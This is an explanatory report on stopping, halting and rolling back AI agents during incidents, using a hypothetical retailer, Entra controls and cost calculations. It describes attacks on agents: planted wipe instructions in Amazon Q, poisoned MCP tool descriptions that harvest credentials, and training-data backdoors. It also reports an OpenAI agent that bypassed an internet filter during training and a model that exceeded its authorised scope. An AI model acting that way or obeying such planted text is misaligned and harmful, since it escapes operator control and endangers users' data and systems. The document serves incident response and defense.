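Even on these figures, more than two in five attempts succeeded despite nearly perfect detection. Since a model wrote the logs, the results may partly reflect its predictions of how each system would behave. Wang and colleagues didn't try to contain live agents, so they have not shown how quickly the levels take effect or whether using them avoids the damage of an abrupt stop.

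### Halting agents in Microsoft Entra

Companies use Microsoft Entra to control which people and programs can sign in to their systems. It now has a separate type of identity for AI agents, and administrators can disable agents one at a time or in groups. An agent needs an access token, a temporary digital pass, for each system it uses, and Entra stops disabled agents mainly by not issuing them these tokens.

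Administrators create agent identities from a blueprint, a shared template that also holds the credentials. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the blueprint's credential first obtains an intermediate token for one agent identity. The agent then exchanges this token for an access token to the system it needs to use. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (an organisation's own area of Entra), according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026).

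Microsoft describes three scopes at which an organisation can stop agents:

| Scope | Effect |
|---|---|
| One agent identity | The agent can't obtain new tokens, but its record and settings remain |
| One blueprint | None of its agents can authenticate, and nobody can create new agents from it |
| All agents in the tenant | Access policies refuse tokens to existing and new agents |

If the retailer used one blueprint for each template, disabling the customer service blueprint would stop the wrong agents when the problem is a bad product sheet. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes a better way to define the class, in which administrators attach their own labels to agents and write a policy that blocks every agent with a given label, whichever blueprint it came from. The retailer could label all agents that read supplier documents and prepare a policy for them in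 advance.

Labels can miss some agents. Someone has to keep the labels correct, and an agent that gained access to the documents last week may not have one yet. Entra also doesn't support label-based policies for agents' user accounts, which some agents have so they can use a mailbox or join chats like a member of staff.

Halting every agent in a tenant takes three policies because an agent can get access in three ways. It can use its own identity, its user account, or the identity of a person it is working for. In the last case the token belongs to the person, so a policy against agent identities doesn't apply. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* has one policy for agent identities, a second for agents' user accounts, and a third that stops people from signing in to agents.

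Some agents would still have access. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed password for software, bypasses Entra's token checks. If the retailer's payment provider accepts such a key, disabling the refund agents in Entra would leave their payment tool working. Agents built in earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may also have ordinary application identities, which policies for agent identities don't cover.

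Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities may break existing agents and affect its own products, such as Copilot Studio and Security Copilot. Some features may fail quietly, leaving support staff with complaints they can't easily explain. Teams blocked from using agent identities may start building agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents, so the next halt would not stop them.

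To reveal such problems beforehand, Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode, which records what they would have blocked. Its step-by-step instructions create the policies in this mode, so someone must later switch them to enforcement. The retailer should do the trial run well before it needs the policies, because an engineer who first followed the instructions during an incident might think the policy had stopped the agents when it was still in report-only mode.

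Deleting a blueprint is a poor substitute for disabling it. Microsoft notes that Entra may take hours or days to begin automatically deleting the blueprint's agent identities. Once they are deleted, administrators have to restore each identity separately, and after 30 days they can't restore them at all.

### How long access outlasts the stop

According to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, a deactivated application immediately stops receiving new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire. A blueprint is a kind of app registration, so the same probably applies to its agents' tokens, although Microsoft's instructions for disabling agents are inconclusive on this.

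According to Microsoft, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes by default, and 75 on average. But in one test by Compass Security, an agent's token was valid for only 599 seconds, just under ten minutes, for reasons that aren't clear. Because lifetimes can vary this much, an operator should measure those of its own tokens.

The remaining time also depends on when the halt comes. If the agents hold separate tokens issued at different times, some will expire almost at once and others much later. For lifetimes L spread evenly between 60 and 90 minutes, the average time left is

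E[L²] / (2 × E[L]) = 5,700 / 150 = 38 minutes

If all the agents share one token and it is new, they could have the full 90 minutes. The following table assumes that nothing else stops them and that 12% of decisions are wrong:

| Access remaining | Further runs | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 | 17 |
| 38 minutes | 530 | 63 |
| 60 minutes | 830 | 100 |
| 90 minutes | 1,250 | 150 |

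An hour of leftover access would therefore allow about 830 more runs after the retailer thought it had halted the agents.

Entra can cancel some tokens early through continuous access evaluation, in which a system rejects a token once it is notified that an administrator has disabled the account. This depends on a particular marker in the token, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that, for software identities, the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft data such as mail and files. It lists companies' own applications as supported and doesn't mention agent identities. The retailer therefore can't rely on the feature to stop a payment through another company's system.

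Replacing 75-minute tokens with 10-minute ones would reduce the delay, but agents would make about seven and a half times as many token requests and would fail sooner if the token service went down. A check at the payment gateway is faster. If the gateway refreshes its list of halted classes every ten seconds, only two or three more runs will start before it blocks them all.

### OpenAI's pause of tool use

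In September 2026, OpenAI halted a class of agents defined by their models' capabilities and access to tools. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), the trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, evaluation and inference (the running of trained models) with "tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

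The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both could have contributed, since a new escape would have been more worrying after those incidents.

The class of agents OpenAI halted was much wider than the run that had failed. This was reasonable if other capable models had similar tools and relied on similar filters, because any of them might have found the same way out. The broad definition of tool use was also reasonable, because an agent that can only look things up can still send information to an outside service.

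The exact scope of OpenAI's halt is less clear. Press reports described a pause in training, but the company's wording also covers tests and other uses of the models. Its own statements are the main public evidence of what it stopped.

At the end of September, OpenAI intended to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

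### A stop can cause its own failure

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the one in November, this time triggered by a switch meant to disable faulty rules. According to the company's report, engineers were gradually releasing a change to how its firewall read web requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, and because customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, the engineers decided to turn it off.

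They did this through a configuration system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds. The change applied a kill switch to a firewall rule that runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had never used the switch on a rule of that type. The software correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced.

The bug had been in the code for years. It affected customers who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules on its older proxy, and their sites returned errors to nearly every request. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carried. The outage began at 08:47 UTC, and engineers ended it about 25 minutes later by reversing the change.

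A class halt could easily trigger the same kind of bug. Suppose the delivery agents ask the product-question agents whether an item is fragile. If the retailer halts the product-question agents and the delivery agents' software can't handle a missing answer, the delivery agents will stop too, even though they were working properly.

Releasing a stop gradually would limit such damage but leave most of the dangerous agents running. The retailer can avoid this conflict by testing the stop when nothing is wrong. Its engineers could halt a few agents of each kind during a quiet hour, including some that are halfway through a payment, and then check the queue, the payment records and every system that waits for a response from those agents. They should repeat the test whenever they add a new kind of agent or tool, because Cloudflare's switch failed the first time anyone used it on that type of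 rule.

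## Failures in which a change and a hostile input combine

A change can make agents vulnerable to hostile text that they used to handle safely. An attacker can also get hostile text into a release, which makes the text itself a deployed change. Both happened in July 2025, and in each case the right way to stop the failure depended on where the cause was, regardless of who had put it there.

### Grok on X

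When users of the social network X mention Grok, a bot run by the AI company xAI, it reads their posts and replies in public. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had accidentally added old instructions to its input at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, and that the language model had not changed.

xAI ran ablations and traced the behaviour to three of the added lines. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep people engaged. A bot that followed these lines in a thread full of hate speech would produce more of it, even if none of the users' posts contained a command.

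Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. At about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled the bot on X, citing increased abusive use. This stopped new replies while staff were still looking for the cause. Other services that used Grok models kept running, which was appropriate if the fault lay in the bot's own code but would have been a mistake if it lay in the model. The halt left the added lines in place, so switching the bot back on without deleting them would have restarted the failure.

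Reversing the update would have removed those lines and kept the bot in service. If staff had done this at 8 AM, the faulty version would have run for nine hours instead of 16. Extremist posts would still have reached the bot, but the bot would no longer have had instructions to copy their tone. By xAI's account, the failure needed both the update and the posts, which is the interaction pattern from the replay test. Deleting its own instructions was much easier for xAI than stopping people from writing hateful posts.

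Staff would have had to reverse the right change, though, and xAI had also just edited the bot's public system prompt, which was another possible cause. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The article cites a programmer who dated the edit to Monday 7 July, while PolitiFact places it on the holiday weekend just before. If xAI's explanation is right, restoring only the old public prompt would have left the harmful lines in the bot's input. Restoring both the prompt and the code to their state before the weekend would have removed both possible causes.

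People outside the company can't separate the effects of the two changes. The news report *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* says the politically incorrect line disappeared from the public prompt late on Tuesday 8 July, hours after the halt. xAI's explanation doesn't mention that line. The line may have contributed, since The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that tests by the New York Times found that Grok's political answers moved with edits to its prompt. But praise for Hitler is much more extreme than a shift in political answers. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which suggests that hostile posts were not always necessary.

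Much of the account therefore depends on what xAI reported: the time of the update, the text it added, the result of the ablation and the claim that other services were unaffected. The company listed the added lines but gave no failure rates with and without them. After deleting them, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This was the right test, but xAI gave no numbers for it either.

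The failure also created new bad input. The bot had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a meme. xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when people asked for its surname and found the meme. xAI then instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This probably helped, but the pages were still online, and neither a halt nor a rollback could remove them.

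### Amazon Q version 1.84.0

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from AWS. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media. In July 2025 an outsider added instructions to the extension's source code for the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. AWS then shipped that code to customers.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to date most of these events:

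| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The outsider adds the instructions to a file in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The outsider adds code that copies the file into production builds only |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers remove the copying code |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The first press report appears |
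| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first security bulletin |

Toulas (2025) gives a different order in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*. He writes that AWS began investigating after researchers' reports on 23 July and released version 1.85.0 the next day. The GitHub timestamps are better evidence of when AWS released it, though the new version may have reached the extension marketplace later. If the timestamps are right, version 1.84.0 was the latest release for about 31 hours, and customers who had installed it waited almost five more days for a public warning.

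AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token with overly broad permissions in its automated build system. The outsider obtained this token and used it to change the code, and the release process automatically included the change. Test builds wouldn't have revealed the instructions, because the copying code acted only in production builds.

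The instructions never reached the agent because of a mistake in the added code. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the code ran when a user opened the extension. It tried to call Amazon Q's separate command-line program, but a syntax error made the call fail. This is why AWS could say that the attack had not worked while some people told reporters that the code had executed. The attacker claims to have made the instructions ineffective on purpose, and told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". AWS first wrote in its bulletin that someone had attempted an unapproved change, and did not acknowledge that customers had received the malicious code until the revision of 25 July.

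Although this was an attack, it would have counted as a faulty change under the replay test. If the code had worked, version 1.84.0 would have tried to wipe the computer whatever the user was doing, and version 1.83.0 would not. Replacing the release removes the instructions, and AWS replaced it with a newer, clean version. AWS also withdrew version 1.84.0, but this only prevented new installs. The extension runs on customers' own computers, so AWS had to ask customers, including any who had made modified copies, to update it.

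If the instructions had worked, AWS would also have needed to halt the agents while customers updated. Halting only the extension might have failed, because the added code called a different program. Any agent that restarted with version 1.84.0 still installed would have received the same instructions again.

A canary release could have reduced the damage but not prevented it. Releasing to 1% of 964,000 installs would still have exposed about 9,600 of them, although the actual number would have been lower because many installs are probably no longer in use. Rolling back the release would not have restored any deleted files.

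AWS also had to revoke and replace the token, because otherwise the attacker could have added the same text to the next release. Wiz's *CodeBreach* later described a related weakness that remained in the same build service. In response, AWS replaced more credentials, checked all its other open-source repositories, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness (AWS, 2026).

### Poisoned training data in a model release

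A new model can also be compromised before the retailer deploys it. Suppose the refund agents' supplier trains a model on web pages that an attacker planted, and a certain phrase in a customer's message now makes the model approve any claim. A rollback helps only if the earlier version uses a clean model. Otherwise the retailer has to halt the agents that depend on the poisoned model until it can switch them to a clean one.

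It's hard to know which version to roll back to, because the failure may begin long after the release. In its experiment with 250 poisoned documents, Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. A model like that would pass a canary release. If the attacker waited three months before using the phrase, the retailer might already have marked the poisoned version as known-good.

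Confirmed attacks of this kind on released models are hard to find. The security company Lakera lists several suspected ones. In one, users could reportedly remove Grok 4's safeguards by typing a short phrase. Lakera thinks this probably happened because the training data included many posts from X about defeating such safeguards. Lakera inferred this from the model's behavior, and confirming it would require xAI's training data.

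There is much better evidence for a case without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal for this personality (the score each answer gets in training) favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

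The habit also spread to answers written without the personality. OpenAI trains new models partly on text from earlier ones, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterward. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The drop in GPT-5.4 therefore didn't show that the problem was solved. OpenAI then added a line to its coding agent's prompt to suppress the mentions. Both measures reduced goblin mentions in models that had already learned the habit. To keep the habit out of later models, OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the training data. Rolling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have removed the habit either, because GPT-5.4 also had it.

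The retailer would face the same difficulty with a harmful habit. A prompt instruction to ignore the attacker's phrase would leave the backdoor in the model, and a slightly different phrase might still trigger it. The supplier has to clean its data and retrain the model. The retailer also has to keep the poisoned model's decisions out of its own training data, or the next model could learn to approve the same claims.

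A supplier may be able to detect the poison directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that a trigger often makes a model's output much less random. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. A model asked for a poem normally has many ways to continue, so near-zero entropy would be suspicious. Near-zero entropy is a weaker sign in refund agents, whose output should be nearly certain when a claim is obvious. Microsoft also found that backdoored models pay attention to the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and that they tend to reveal the data used to poison them.

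### A tool whose description changes

Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool provider's server sends a description of each tool, and the agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's input. The provider can change a description at any time, and agents may start using the new one without their operator deploying anything.

Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how an attacker could exploit a tool after it has been approved. A finance team connects its agent to an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details, and approves the tool without a separate security review. Later, someone adds a hidden instruction to the tool's description, telling the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach them to its next call (The Hacker News, 2026). The new description would go live without review in any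 system that doesn't ask for approval again when a description changes.

A real campaign used the same weakness in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) examines an MCP server that offered two harmless-looking tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After three calls from a client, the server replaced its ordinary descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. One GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes, and most would have connected the project to the server. None of the projects had accepted the change through GitHub's usual process when Fogel checked, so this is evidence of an attempt, not of successful theft.

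Whether a rollback works depends on when the retailer connected the tool. If version 42 of the refund agents added the malicious server, returning to version 41 disconnects it. If version 41 was already using the server, both versions receive the same instructions, and the retailer has to block the tool for every agent that uses it. The retailer can block it at the gateway without stopping the agents' other work, provided they have a fallback. Agents that have already read the altered description need to stop until engineers have cleared it from their sessions and memory.

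Halting and restarting the agents without blocking the tool could hide the problem for a while. The Deadbugz server counts each client's calls in memory, so an agent that reconnects as a new client could receive harmless descriptions for three calls. The retailer might then think the restart had fixed the agents. Replays could mislead engineers in the same way if each one started a new connection and made only one or two calls. The engineers should simulate the tool, replay the descriptions recorded in the original run, and compare the results with those from the approved descriptions.

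The retailer then has to replace any credentials that the agents may have exposed. Fogel recommends saving the client's logs before cleaning up, since they can show which descriptions changed and what the agents did next. He also recommends fingerprinting each tool's description when the operator approves it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. Software can compare fingerprints whenever a description arrives and require new approval if they differ.

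This wouldn't catch a tool that changes its behaviour but keeps its description. Fogel describes a counterfeit MCP package for the email service Postmark, which gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing emails. Reinstalling the earlier version could have stopped the copying, but removing the package altogether would have been safer because both versions came from the same counterfeiter.

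### Classifying failures by what has to be removed

In each of these cases, the operator can choose a stop by asking what has to be removed and where it is. Whether someone meant harm is much less useful, because the same stop often works for an attack and an honest mistake:

| What has to be removed | An attack | A mistake | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or code in a release | Amazon Q 1.84.0 | The old instructions added to Grok's input | Replacing the release with a clean version |
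| A habit learned in training | A planted backdoor | OpenAI's goblins | Using a model without the habit, and cleaning the data before training another |
| Text that a tool's provider sends | The Deadbugz descriptions | A badly worded update to a description | Blocking the tool, or restoring and enforcing the approved description |
| An entry in stored data | A falsified return period | A typing error in the return period | Correcting or deleting the entry and its copies |

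Engineers can ask whether a suspected cause would still reach the agents after a rollback. If so, they have to block it at its source or halt every agent it reaches. Otherwise, the rollback removes that cause from service.

When a failure needs two causes, removing either one stops it, so the operator should start with the one they can remove faster. They should still address the other, because a later change could trigger the failure again.

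Intent matters more once the failure has stopped. After an honest mistake, correcting the product sheet and checking for similar errors may be enough. After an attack, the retailer also has to find out how the attacker changed the sheet, because they can change it again.

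## Choosing the first stop before the cause is known

The retailer will often have to choose its first step before it knows what to remove. Engineers who keep services running usually advise undoing the latest change. Security teams tend to isolate the affected system and preserve evidence, which for agents often means a class halt. Either can be right, depending on how likely a change is to have caused the failure and how bad each mistake would be.

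### Undoing the latest change

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to ignore their instinct to look for the root cause and first get the system working as well as it can, just as novice pilots learn to fly the plane before they troubleshoot. Surfing Complexity's *A plea for help* (2026), a reliability engineer's open letter to researchers, also distinguishes responding to an incident from debugging.

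In *Generic mitigations*, an O'Reilly article published with Google, Mace (2020) recommends preparing tools that reduce the damage from many kinds of outage and that engineers can use without fully understanding what went wrong. The most common is probably a rollback. Mace argues that teams should try to shorten the time until users stop suffering, because building these tools is much easier than speeding up diagnosis.

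This advice assumes that a recent change is a likely cause. Google reasons that a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a configuration change or a shift in load. But a new supplier document can affect the refund agents as much as a new prompt can, and the retailer may not record the document's arrival as a change.

The rollback also has to be quick and safe. A staged-rollout flag makes it quick, but Mace warns that far too many teams think they have safe rollbacks and discover during an outage that they don't. Knight Capital's attempted rollback spread its failure to seven more servers. *Design for Recovery* points out that rolling back an unstable release may also bring back security vulnerabilities. If version 42 had added a filter against hidden instructions, returning to version 41 would remove that filter, possibly in the middle of an attack.

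A less obvious assumption is that users suffer because the service isn't working, in which case halting it would gain nothing. That is true of a typical outage, but a failing refund agent is still working, and its actions cause the harm. Google makes an exception for a similar case, where a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery and freezing the system may be better than letting it run.

Mace also says that engineers need to diagnose a failure enough to know what kind it is. Moving traffic away from a server with a faulty release achieves little if the next server receives the same release 30 minutes later. Similarly, returning to version 41 would achieve little if both versions read the altered product sheet.

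### Isolating the agents and preserving evidence

The main US government guide to security incidents tells organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate thoroughly (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). It doesn't require isolation first in every case, but it says that most incidents need some containment. It also warns that deliberately leaving an attacker active to gather evidence can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems.

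Guidance for AI systems is more specific. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends disabling an agent's tools, quarantining suspect document sources and resetting memory. It also recommends making forensic copies before containment. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a software-security organisation, advises teams to quarantine abnormal sessions and separate the affected model from other systems.

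The case for isolation is strongest when an attacker benefits from delay. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that AI incidents scale quickly, particularly when a company has connected a model to email, file storage and internal documents. This reasoning applies more to a stolen credential, or a hidden instruction that tells agents to copy it, than to a mistyped return period, although that error can still cost the retailer a lot of money.

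Many agent failures involve no attacker, according to *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells risk-management products. In one case OWASP describes, Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. There was no intruder to shut out, but switching off the chatbot would have protected other passengers.

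The organization also has to be able to tolerate the disruption that isolation causes. A security team can often disconnect one infected computer while the rest of the company keeps working. Meghnagi and colleagues note that fully shutting down an AI assistant that serves customers may be the safest choice but also a costly one.

Preserving evidence is very important with agents, because their memory keeps changing and a replay may not give the same output. CoSAI considers it essential to preserve the original output.

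Even so, engineers should often stop the harm before making copies. If the failure costs $40,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay for copying costs almost $7,000. Blocking payments at the gateway doesn't alter the memory or the documents, so engineers can block payments first and make the copies immediately afterwards. They should make the copies before anyone resets the memory, because a reset could destroy the evidence they need.

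The two positions overlap. Google uses the same incident-management method for reliability and security incidents, though it says recovery has unique elements when an attacker is active. CoSAI's summary lists returning to an earlier model as a form of containment, alongside disabling tools. Both groups want to limit the harm before they have a full explanation. They differ mainly in which stop they would try first, and the retailer can compare the expected costs of each.

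### A decision rule

Suppose the refund agents complete 20,000 runs a day and get 12% of their decisions wrong. They make about 100 wrong decisions an hour, and if each costs $400, the failure costs $40,000 an hour. A halt costs $6,000 an hour, or about $7 for each delayed request, while a rollback costs almost nothing. Engineers need four hours to diagnose the failure.

Let p be the probability that a deployed change caused the failure. Engineers can estimate p from production records and replays. It should include failures that needed both a change and a hostile input, because a rollback would stop those too.

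If the retailer halts the agents until the diagnosis is finished, the cost is the same whatever the cause:

4 × $6,000 = $24,000

If it only rolls back, it avoids further harm when a change is at fault. Otherwise the harm continues for four hours, so the expected cost is

(1 − p) × 4 × $40,000 = (1 − p) × $160,000

This is less than $24,000 only if p is above 0.85. The threshold is one minus the ratio of the halt's hourly cost to the hourly harm, so it doesn't depend on how long the diagnosis takes. A team therefore has to be fairly sure that the change was at fault if it plans to roll back and leave the agents running while it investigates.

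The retailer can do better by rolling back, watching for 15 minutes and halting the agents only if the harm continues. If a change wasn't at fault, it pays for 15 minutes of harm followed by a halt of three and three-quarter hours:

(1 − p) × (0.25 × $40,000 + 3.75 × $6,000) = (1 − p) × $32,500

Rolling back first is cheaper than an immediate halt once p exceeds about 0.26. The retailer risks an extra $8,500 for a chance to save $24,000, so it can make sense even when a change probably isn't the cause.

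These are the expected costs at several values of p:

| Probability that a change is the cause | Immediate halt | Rollback alone | Rollback, then a halt if harm continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $24,000 | $134,400 | $27,300 |
| 44% | $24,000 | $89,600 | $18,200 |
| 70% | $24,000 | $48,000 | $9,750 |
| 90% | $24,000 | $16,000 | $3,250 |

The first three rows use the retailer's own estimates: 70% at the start, then 16% after it compared the two versions, or 44% if the versions shared a memory. Halting immediately is the cheapest option only at 16%, where it saves $3,300 compared with rolling back first. At 70%, it would waste $14,250. If the retailer can't tell which estimate is right, wrongly rolling back first usually costs less than wrongly halting.

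The answer changes if the harm is small. If only 3% of decisions were wrong and each error cost $50, the harm would be about $1,250 an hour. A halt would cost more than that, so the retailer should roll back and keep the agents running while it investigates.

Someone also needs the authority to make the decision. In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, and the legal team is consulted. Waiting half an hour for everyone to agree would cause $20,000 in harm, twice as much as the 15-minute watch. The retailer should therefore agree on the rule in advance and let the engineer on duty apply it.

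### Conditions for the 15-minute watch

The threshold of 0.26 assumes that harm is quickly visible, reversible and steady, and that the rollback works if a change is at fault. Here, reversible means that the retailer can put things right for the $40,000 an hour already in the calculation. Different conditions can move the threshold a long way:

| Condition | Rollback first is cheaper when p exceeds |
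|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.26 |
| The watch takes 5 minutes | 0.11 |
| The watch takes an hour | 0.59 |
| Diagnosis takes one hour instead of four | 0.59 |
| The rollback fails half the time when a change is at fault | 0.52 |
| The watch has a 10% chance of missing harm that continues | 0.47 |
| Harm doubles every five minutes during the watch | 0.57 |
| A partial halt stops the harm for $2,000 an hour | 0.54 |

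The last row is a reason to prepare read-only and approval modes, which make stopping first reasonable in more cases.

Someone has to check the decisions, because watching a chart of complaints for 15 minutes wouldn't be enough. Customers who receive money they aren't owed have little reason to complain. At two minutes per decision, five auditors could check about 37 decisions in 15 minutes. They would expect to find four or five mistakes if the failure continued and fewer than one if it had stopped. If two or more mistakes triggered a halt, the check would miss a continuing failure about 5% of the time and cause an unnecessary halt about as often.

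The auditors should check only runs that started after the rollback. Otherwise version 42's unfinished runs could make a successful rollback look like a failure.

A pause in the errors can also mislead the team. Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed again in November 2025 while the cause was still present. Meghnagi and colleagues note that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. If the altered sheet concerns a product that customers mostly return in the evening, the team might find nothing wrong at ten in the morning. They should keep checking after the first 15 minutes and stay ready to halt the agents.

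### Leaked data and delayed harm

The retailer can try to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't make an outsider forget a customer's address. Suppose a hidden instruction may be making agents email customer records to an outside address. If another 15 minutes would expose records worth $500,000 in compensation and penalties, the expected cost of rolling back first becomes

(1 − p) × ($32,500 + $500,000) = (1 − p) × $532,500

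The retailer would then need to be more than 95% sure that a change was at fault. It will rarely be that sure before the replays finish, so it should immediately halt the agents and block them from sending email. The calculation also counts only the retailer's costs, but customers whose details leak may suffer harm that the retailer never pays for.

Delayed harm also removes the reason for watching. Suppose the agents are writing false return periods into memory that will cause wrong refunds next week. The next 15 minutes will look normal whether or not the rollback worked, so the team has effectively chosen rollback alone. The threshold goes back to 0.85, or higher if the team closes the incident and the harm lasts longer than four hours.

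Before an incident happens, the retailer should therefore look at what its agents can do. Rolling back first may be sensible for agents that pay ordinary refunds. Halting should usually come first for agents that can delete records, send data outside the company or change something nobody checks for days.

### Doing both at once

The retailer could halt the agents and return to version 41 at the same time. A common objection is that it wouldn't know which measure had worked. Google warns more generally that confounding factors can make a test misleading, and that an active test can have side effects that change later results. If the team also deletes the product sheet and the agents work properly after restarting, it won't know whether version 42 or the sheet was at fault.

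The objection matters for the repair, but it is a poor reason to let the harm continue. Engineers can use replays to find the cause afterwards. Until then, they should quarantine the sheet instead of deleting it, and record the time of each step. Google's *Incident Response* recommends keeping a working record of debugging and mitigation during an incident.

The retailer can also get an answer from live requests without exposing all its customers to possible failures. It could halt the agents, load version 41 and let through a random quarter of requests for half an hour. This would produce about 100 decisions, enough to distinguish a 12% failure rate from a 1% rate. Both versions would have to read the same documents and memory as before, or the team would again be testing two things at once.

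If a change was at fault, this trial costs $2,250, because three-quarters of the requests wait for half an hour. If not, it costs $28,250, including $5,000 of harm during the trial and the cost of a full halt for the remaining three and a half hours. With these numbers, the trial is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.16 and 0.65. At p = 0.5, its expected cost is $15,250, compared with $16,250 for rolling back everyone and watching. The saving is small, but the trial exposes only a quarter of the customers to possible harm.

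### Attackers who want a halt

If a halt is easy to trigger, attackers can use it to disrupt the service. Dehghantanha lists denial of service and running up a victim's bills among the goals of people who attack agents. If one suspicious line in a document halted the refund agents for four hours, someone could cost the retailer $24,000 a day by planting a new line each morning.

Suspicious text alone should therefore not halt a whole class. The software can quarantine the document automatically and send the affected requests to staff, while a wider halt requires evidence that agents have done something wrong or are about to. CoSAI's short-term measures include blocking particular users and limiting request rates. Nelson and colleagues recommend letting staff choose containment measures, instead of or in addition to automatic ones. They also suggest considering how long each measure will last.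 For example, an automatic halt could expire after ten minutes unless a person extends it. That works only if someone is always on duty, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the halt to expire.

A halt can be worthwhile even if an attacker wanted it. If hidden text is making the agents lose $40,000 an hour, the retailer is still better off stopping them when the halt costs $6,000 an hour. It should then block the source of the text so that the same text can't force another halt.

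Attackers could also provoke a rollback. Someone who knows that version 42 blocks a trick that worked on version 41 might send it requests designed to produce errors, hoping that engineers will restore version 41. Teams can guard against this by keeping security fixes outside the agent's version, for example at the payment gateway, so that a rollback doesn't remove them. If a fix has to be part of the version, the team should add it to the known-good version before relying on that version in an emergency.

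### When people depend on the agents

In care or emergency work, halting agents can itself injure people. Suppose a hospital's agents sort 600 patient messages an hour, 12 of them urgent. If the agents start filing 12% of the urgent messages as routine, they delay one or two urgent messages an hour. If the hospital halts the agents with nobody to replace them, it delays all 12 every hour.

Five nurses who each read one message a minute could handle half the messages. If they replaced the agents, about six urgent messages an hour would wait. If the agents kept running and the nurses checked half of the messages filed as routine, fewer than one urgent message an hour would be missed. Replacing the agents would be safer than leaving them unchecked only if the hospital had enough staff to handle at least 88% of the messages.

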